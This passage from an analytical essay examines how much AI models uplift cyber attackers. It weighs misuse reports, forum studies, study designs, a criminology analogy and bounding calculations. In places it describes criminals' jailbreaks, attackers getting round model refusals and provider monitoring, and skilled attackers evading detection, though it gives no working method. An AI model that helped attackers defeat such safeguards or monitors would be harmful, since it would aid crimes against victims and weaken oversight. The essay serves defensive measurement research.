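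Even if most criminals on these forums gained little, the models may have been able to help them more. Two sources give actor-limited explanations for the small gains. The University of Strathclyde, where one of the Cambridge study's researchers works, suggested that many criminals lack the skills, time or resources to turn AI into new capabilities. Sophos' *AI in the underground* similarly describes forum members asking each other for help with basic setup.

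Hughes and colleagues also point to safeguards. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, often stopped working within a week. Programming also rarely held these criminals back, because they could already buy or copy the code they needed.

| Source | Evidence and period | Result | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations of break-ins, 2025 | Breaches not the direct result of AI | Undetected spies, and attackers whose victims don't call in investigators |
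| Verizon's breach counts | More than 22,000 breaches, 2025 data | Flaws overtook stolen passwords, with no measure of AI's share | Attackers whose victims never notice or report a breach |
| Verizon's AI section | 793 actors sanctioned by Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | AI scales up known techniques | Attackers Anthropic did not catch, and users of other models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 forum threads, November 2022 to December 2025 | No major disruption | Invitation-only groups and larger organisations |
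| Dupont and colleagues | 163 forum threads, January to July 2025 | Mostly experiments | Experts who keep their methods private |

A skilled group that steals secrets quietly, runs its own model and avoids forums could be missing from every row of the table. A skilled ransomware gang could also avoid the forums and Anthropic's models, but it would have to tell its victims about the attack to collect a ransom.

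### The sceptics' case

CSIS sees efficiency as AI's main contribution so far. It adds that AI-written malware often needs a person to repair it and that fully autonomous attacks remain rare. It therefore wants defenders to prioritize basic protections, such as better identity checks and faster software updates, over preparing for hypothetical autonomous attacks.

The evidence from 2025 supports that advice, but CSIS also thinks AI can help some attackers a lot. It cites CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups gain the most, and describes one capable operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The operator directed every stage, but CSIS believes the operator achieved far more than would have been possible without AI.

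Other sceptics have criticised exaggerated statistics. A report by the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security claimed, based on more than 2,800 incidents, that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. Several prominent security researchers dismissed the report, and its publishers temporarily withdrew it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, the claim seems to rest on the assumption that any group known to have used AI for anything was also using it to create malware. If a gang that carried out 500 attacks had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 500 could count as AI-enabled.

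The critics were right about the 80% figure, which Dupont and colleagues also call "hyperbolic". But the true share is still unknown, and discrediting that figure doesn't show that the share is small.

In Tech Monitor, David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, calls the known examples of AI in ransomware "exceptions rather than proof of a broader pattern". He argues that the best ransomware groups already write their own code and improve it through real attacks, whereas AI-generated malware has not been tested this way. This is a good reason to expect AI to add little to their malware, but Sancho accepts that it may help them with research and deception. He also notes that a provider can end an attack by cutting off access. This can take time, though. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, used stolen access keys for a month.

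### Assuming the worst about attackers nobody has seen

It is also a mistake to infer that uplift must be high because the best attackers are hidden. Someone who believes this can explain any report. If the cases involve amateurs, the experts must be hiding. If they involve state-linked groups that made modest use of AI, those groups must have done their serious work elsewhere. If the cases are alarming, the hidden uplift has been detected. Each explanation may be right in a particular case, but no report can support a belief that fits every possible report. Sceptics can make the same mistake by dismissing every alarming case as marketing.

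If an alarming year would be evidence of large uplift, then a quiet year is evidence against it. Suppose victims have an 80% chance of reporting an alarming year if uplift is large, and a 30% chance if it is small. A reader who starts out 50% confident that uplift is large should be 73% confident after an alarming year and 22% confident after a quiet one.

Anyone who argues that experts are misusing AI undetected also has to explain why their victims are hidden. This is easy for espionage, and for uplift that saves attackers time without adding victims, but much harder for ransomware. If AI had made skilled gangs ten times as productive in 2025, thousands of companies would have found their files locked, whether or not any AI provider had noticed the gangs.

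### Fraud and rare catastrophes

The absence of a recorded rise in harm would be most informative about fraud, which is common and costs its victims money, often quickly. Many victims never report it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. But reports would still show a trend if the reporting rate stayed steady. At a steady 15%, a rise from 100,000 to 200,000 frauds a year would raise reports from 15,000 to 30,000.

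The record on fraud does show some signs of uplift, though. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that AI tools significantly boost the scale and profitability of online scams. They caution that this may be true of only a small group of early adopters, and successful scammers may also be more likely to buy AI tools. Hughes and colleagues found more mixed results: romance scammers used AI to handle more victims at once, but complained that people had become warier of automated messages and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. Even so, the sceptical argument has less support for fraud than for malware, although fraud is where an absence of visible uplift would have been most convincing.

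For rare catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon, an empty record is weak evidence of low uplift, even if everyone would notice the event. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year without AI, and that AI either leaves it there or raises it to 10%. The chance of three years without an attack would be 97% if AI made no difference and 73% if it raised the risk tenfold. After three such years, a reader who started at 50% should be only 57% confident that AI made no difference. Reaching 95% would take about 31 years without an attack, and the models would have changed many times by then.

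## What evidence could separate the two explanations?

The two explanations disagree most about how much skilled attackers could have gained from the models. Four kinds of study could test this.

| Study design | Prediction if models were the limit | Prediction if attackers were the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same attackers before and after they adopt AI | Skilled attackers gain little | Skilled attackers gain much more than beginners |
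| Give people at every level of skill the same model and task | Experts gain little | Experts gain much more than novices |
| Follow the same attackers through the release of a better model | Skilled attackers gained little from the old model and do much better soon after the release | Skilled attackers were already gaining a lot from the old model |
| Compare providers' cases with cases found in other ways | The other cases also show small gains, even for skilled attackers | The other cases include skilled attackers who gained a lot from the same models |

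Any result would apply only to the models studied, since weak models could have been the main limit in 2024 and weak attackers in 2026.

### The same attackers before and after they adopt AI

Researchers could follow a set of attackers from before they started using AI until well after. Their earlier record would be the baseline for their skill, so researchers would not have to guess it from work that AI had already improved.

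The main flaw in comparing a gang's attacks before and after it adopts AI is that other things change at the same time. Suppose a gang breached 10 firms in 2023 and 14 in 2024, then adopted AI and breached 20 in 2025. Compared with 2024, AI seems to have added six breaches. But the gang's total had already risen by four the year before and would have reached 18 on that trend, so AI may have added only two. Researchers could check the trend against similar gangs that don't use AI, but these are becoming hard to find.

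*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this kind. It examines nearly 23,000 articles that DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website, published before and after its operators began using AI. The BBC and Clemson University had exposed the site in December 2023. The operators doubled their output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the articles did not become less credible or persuasive.

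This is fairly good evidence that AI helped a state-backed operation produce more. But extra money or staff could explain part of the increase, and one site can't show whether skilled operators gain more than unskilled ones. The increase is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that influence operations had not gained much larger audiences, because a site can publish twice as many articles without attracting more readers.

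Propaganda sites suit this design because their output is public and dated. Most hackers leave no such record, but many ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay. Researchers could count those victims over time, although they would have to find out when each gang began using AI.

### One model and one task at every level of skill

A trial can measure the baseline directly by having half the people at each skill level work without AI. The trials so far have either left experts out or tested small numbers of them with models from 2024.

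Recruiting enough experts would be difficult. Suppose AI raises the completion rate by 30 percentage points among experts and 10 points among novices. If completion rates are around 50%, researchers would need nearly 200 people in each of four groups (experts and novices, with and without AI) to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference between those gains. Almost 400 of them would have to be experts, while RAND's study had 157 participants in total. Counting how many steps each person completes, rather than only who finishes, would reduce the number needed.

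Researchers could also pool the results of several smaller trials if the trials used the same tasks and measures. RAND recommends standard benchmarks for uplift in hacking, and wants researchers to concentrate on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For example, if an attacker gets into ten networks a month but has time to explore only one, help with breaking into more networks would add no victims, while help with exploring them could add several.

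The main flaw of such trials is that the participants aren't attackers. A security consultant in a one-day trial works on assigned tasks, while a criminal can pick easier targets, spend months building scaffolding, and drop whatever isn't profitable. A trial could therefore show that experts can get a lot from a model without showing that attackers do. It would still be a good test of the model-limited explanation, under which nobody could have gained much.

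### The same attackers when a better model comes out

A new model changes attackers' capabilities much faster than they can learn new skills, so for a few months after a release, a provider could follow the accounts that were already misusing its old model. It would need to grade each person's skill from evidence that predates their use of AI.

Suppose attackers who switch to the new model go from four breaches a month to nine, while attackers who keep the old one go from four to five. The new model seems to have added about four breaches a month, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They might not have, because the most ambitious attackers probably switch first. A provider that releases the model to some customers earlier, for reasons unrelated to skill, can compare those groups instead.

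The results for skilled attackers would be the most useful, since a jump in what beginners can do fits both explanations. If skilled attackers gained little from the old model and a lot from the new one, the old model was probably too weak to help them much.

The main flaw is that the set of attackers is hard to hold constant. The provider keeps banning people, so the accounts that last through the study belong to those best at avoiding detection. One person may also use several accounts or move to a competitor. Safeguards often change with the model, so an attacker may get less help from a more capable model. The provider mostly sees requests, so it would need evidence from victims to count breaches.

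Anthropic's comparison of two half-years of banned accounts is not this design, because it did not follow the same attackers.

### Cases that do not start with a provider

Investigators sometimes learn about an attacker's use of AI from the attacker's own equipment, such as a laptop seized by police or an unprotected server found by a security company. These cases can include attackers the AI provider never noticed, and they may show more of the operation than chat logs do.

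Some cases of this kind exist, including the attacker who got into 600 firewalls and the one whose instructions to Claude Code were obtained by Gambit Security. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes another, in which Check Point Research monitored the equipment an attacker was using to develop malware called VoidLink. The company used the attacker's internal documents and code to reconstruct how the attacker had used AI and how long the work had taken. A timeline like that helps estimate uplift because experienced programmers can judge how long the same work would have taken without AI.

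To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to collect many such cases and compare them with providers' cases involving the same models. They could then estimate how often providers catch attackers at each skill level. Suppose police seize devices from 50 beginners and 50 experienced criminals who all misused one company's model. If the company had already banned 20 of the beginners and one of the experienced criminals, its detection rates would be about 40% and 2%.

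The main flaw is that every route misses some attackers. Careless attackers are more likely to leave servers unprotected, and police may concentrate on the criminals who steal the most money. If careless attackers are more likely both to have their devices seized by police and to be banned, the overlap between the two groups will make the provider's detection rates look higher than they are.

Google already compares Gemini logs with evidence from real break-ins, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, so the company has some of the material for a study like this. The essay also suggests decoy systems that attract AI agents and record what they do. These could reveal attackers regardless of which model they used, but experts might recognise the decoys and stay away.

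### How criminologists tested a similar idea

Criminologists have had the same problem with intelligence tests. *Intelligence and Crime* (Wright) reports that people with criminal records score eight to ten points lower on average than people without them. People with lower scores may commit more crime, or everyone may offend equally often and the police may mostly catch the less able. The second explanation is called the differential detection hypothesis.

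In *IQ and delinquency* (1988), Moffitt and Silva tested this hypothesis on 13-year-olds from a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand. The study covered children born there consecutively between April 1972 and March 1973 (Moffitt and Silva, *Neuropsychological Deficit and Self-Reported Delinquency in an Unselected Birth Cohort*, 1988). It therefore included young offenders whether or not the police knew about them.

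The researchers identified undetected offenders by asking the children what they had done. They then compared three groups:

- children whom the police had caught offending
- children who reported a similar amount and seriousness of offending but were unknown to the police
- children who were not delinquent

If the police had mainly caught the less able offenders, the ones they missed should have scored higher. Moffitt and Silva found no significant difference between the two groups, and both scored significantly lower than children who were not delinquent. *Spatial but not verbal cognitive deficits at age 3 years* (Raine, Yaralian and colleagues, 2002) puts the gap at about six points on verbal tests and five on non-verbal ones, whether or not the police had caught the offenders.

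A result like this depends on the children telling the truth. The same research team had developed a questionnaire for self-reported offending and judged it reliable and valid enough for research, according to the Dunedin Study's *Publications*. Moffitt and Henry (1989) later made a similar comparison in *Neuropsychological assessment of executive functions in self-reported delinquents*, using tests of executive functions, the mental skills used in planning and self-control. They also found that offenders known to the police did no worse than equally delinquent children who had escaped detection.

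Later American studies point the other way. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used a national survey that followed adolescents into adulthood and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found that young offenders who did better at school were less likely to be arrested.

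Moffitt and Silva's result may still be right for 13-year-olds in Dunedin. Ability might matter more for adult crimes, which can need more planning, or the difference may have been too small for their study to detect. Wright thinks the differential detection hypothesis has some support, because test scores are more closely related to official crime records than to self-reported crime. But he notes that most studies also find a link with self-reported crime, which differential detection doesn't easily explain. The police may catch less able offenders somewhat more often, but this may not account for most of the gap.

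The Dunedin study's method applies to AI misuse better than its result does. A useful study would find misusers without relying on a provider to catch them, then compare their skill with that of the people the provider caught. The Dunedin result is also a reason not to assume that detection catches weak attackers more often than skilled ones just because that sounds plausible.

But skilled hackers learn to avoid detection as part of their job, while a clever 13-year-old shoplifter may be no better at it than a less clever one. So the provider's detection rate could vary strongly with hacking skill even if police detection barely varied with IQ in Dunedin.

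The data would also be much harder to get. The children took their intelligence tests without help, whereas an analyst may have to judge an attacker's skill from work that AI improved. There is no complete list of hackers to sample from, and professional criminals have good reason to lie on a questionnaire. Moffitt and Silva only needed to compare ability, but a study of AI misuse would also have to estimate what each attacker could have done without AI.

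### How far assumptions can narrow the range

Until better data exist, an analyst can still calculate how high or low the average uplift could be. In the invented World B, the provider caught 36.2% of misusers, and their average uplift was 5.2 extra breaches a year. Suppose the analyst knows both figures, and knows that nobody gains fewer than 0 or more than 100 breaches. The average for all misusers is then:

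Average uplift = 0.362 × 5.2 + 0.638 × (average uplift of the uncaught)

The average gain is about 1.9 if the uncaught attackers gained nothing and about 65.7 if they all gained 100. The case files alone can't rule out any value between those two figures. The true average in World B was 9.5.

The actual uncertainty is wider because nobody knows what share of misusers providers catch. If the 5.2 figure came from only 5% of misusers, the figure for all misusers could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 95.3.

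An analyst can narrow the range by making assumptions about the attackers who were not caught. The lower rows of the table are based on three assumptions: attackers are either weak or strong, weak attackers gain 5 and strong ones gain 50 whether or not they are caught, and the provider is no better at catching strong attackers than weak ones.

| Assumption | Possible average uplift |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains between 0 and 100 | 1.9 to 65.7 |
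| The uncaught also gain at least as much as the caught, on average | 5.2 to 65.7 |
| Two kinds of attacker, and the provider catches at least 1% of the strong | 5.2 to 14.0 |
| Two kinds of attacker, and the provider catches at least 2% of the strong | 5.2 to 9.5 |
| Two kinds of attacker, and the provider catches at least 10% of the strong | 5.2 to 5.9 |

Assumptions about detection narrow the range so much because they limit how many strong attackers the provider could have missed. The provider caught two, so if it catches at least 2% of strong attackers, there are at most 100 of them. Those 100 would have gained 5,000 breaches in total and the other 900 misusers 4,500, so the average is at most 9.5 breaches per misuser. If the provider catches at least 10%, there are at most 20 strong attackers, and the average can't exceed 5.9.

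These limits don't account for chance, which matters when the files contain only two strong attackers. With 350 strong attackers and a detection rate of 2%, the provider would usually catch about seven, but would catch two or fewer about 3% of the time. In that unlikely case, the true average would be about 20.8, far above the table's limit of 9.5.

The narrower ranges are also only as reliable as their assumptions. A sceptic could assume that uncaught attackers gain no more on average than caught ones, which would give a range of 1.9 to 5.2. Analysts should therefore state the assumption behind any range they give, so that readers who disagree can calculate their own.

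A provider could measure its detection rates. It could hire testers of different skill to pursue the same forbidden goals from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who look for misuse, and count how many of the accounts those staff ban. Testers would have less to lose than real criminals and might be less careful, so the provider would probably overestimate how many skilled attackers it catches. Even a rough figure would help readers decide which row of the table to believe.

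### What a misuse report should state

Providers could make their existing reports much more useful by adding a few facts to each case. The invented example below describes an attacker who breached 20 firms in three months.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker's skill apart from AI, and the evidence for it | Low: failed at two simple break-ins before using AI, and has no known training |
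| The model version, dates and tools | Version 4.1 from March to May 2026, through a coding agent |
| Refusals | The model refused 60 of 400 requests, and the attacker got round 15 of those refusals |
| Estimated baseline | 3 to 8 firms in the same three months, with no AI from any company |
| How the company found and chose the case | A tip from a security firm: one of 12 published cases from 150 bans, chosen because the victims were hospitals |

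From these facts, a reader can estimate that AI added 12 to 17 breaches, and can tell which tests of a comparable model to check that estimate against. The facts also show that the estimate applies to a beginner and that the case isn't typical of the 150 people the company banned.

Evidence about the attacker's skill should come from outside the AI-assisted attack wherever possible. If the company has no such evidence, it should say it doesn't know how skilled the attacker was. Grades from different companies would be easier to compare if every company used the same scale, such as Murray and colleagues' five levels.

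The baseline will usually be the least certain figure. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many attempts an attacker makes in a year, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. A wide range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. They argue that even uncertain numbers are worth publishing, because experts can then see where they disagree.

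Companies should report how many of an attacker's requests they blocked as well as giving examples, because a company that describes one blocked request could have blocked nearly all of them or almost none. They should also report how many people they banned at each skill level and how many of those cases they published. Readers could then tell whether strong attackers were missing from the bans or only from the report.

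RAND wants regulators to require AI developers to report how much uplift their models might provide. It also recommends that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. If investigators could use it to check whether an AI company had already banned the attacker behind a break-in, the results would gradually show how often providers miss attackers at different skill levels.

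Privacy and security would limit what such a database could contain. Chat logs may include victims' stolen data, and some suspected users will turn out to be innocent. A company that explains how it caught one attacker also teaches others what to avoid. Publishing working exploits or the prompts that defeated a safeguard would help attackers more directly.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that providers share findings when it suits them, and that often only the victim and its hired investigators have the evidence from a break-in. The essay proposes a government-founded exchange that would combine information from AI providers, cloud companies and others in the public interest.

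Companies could give researchers much of what they need by publishing counts of attackers for each skill level, model and detection route, without releasing any chats. Statistical agencies often hide very small counts to protect people's identities, but in World B that rule would hide the two strong attackers among the 362 who got caught. Vetted researchers would need the full figures, under rules against publishing anything that could identify a person or compromise an investigation.
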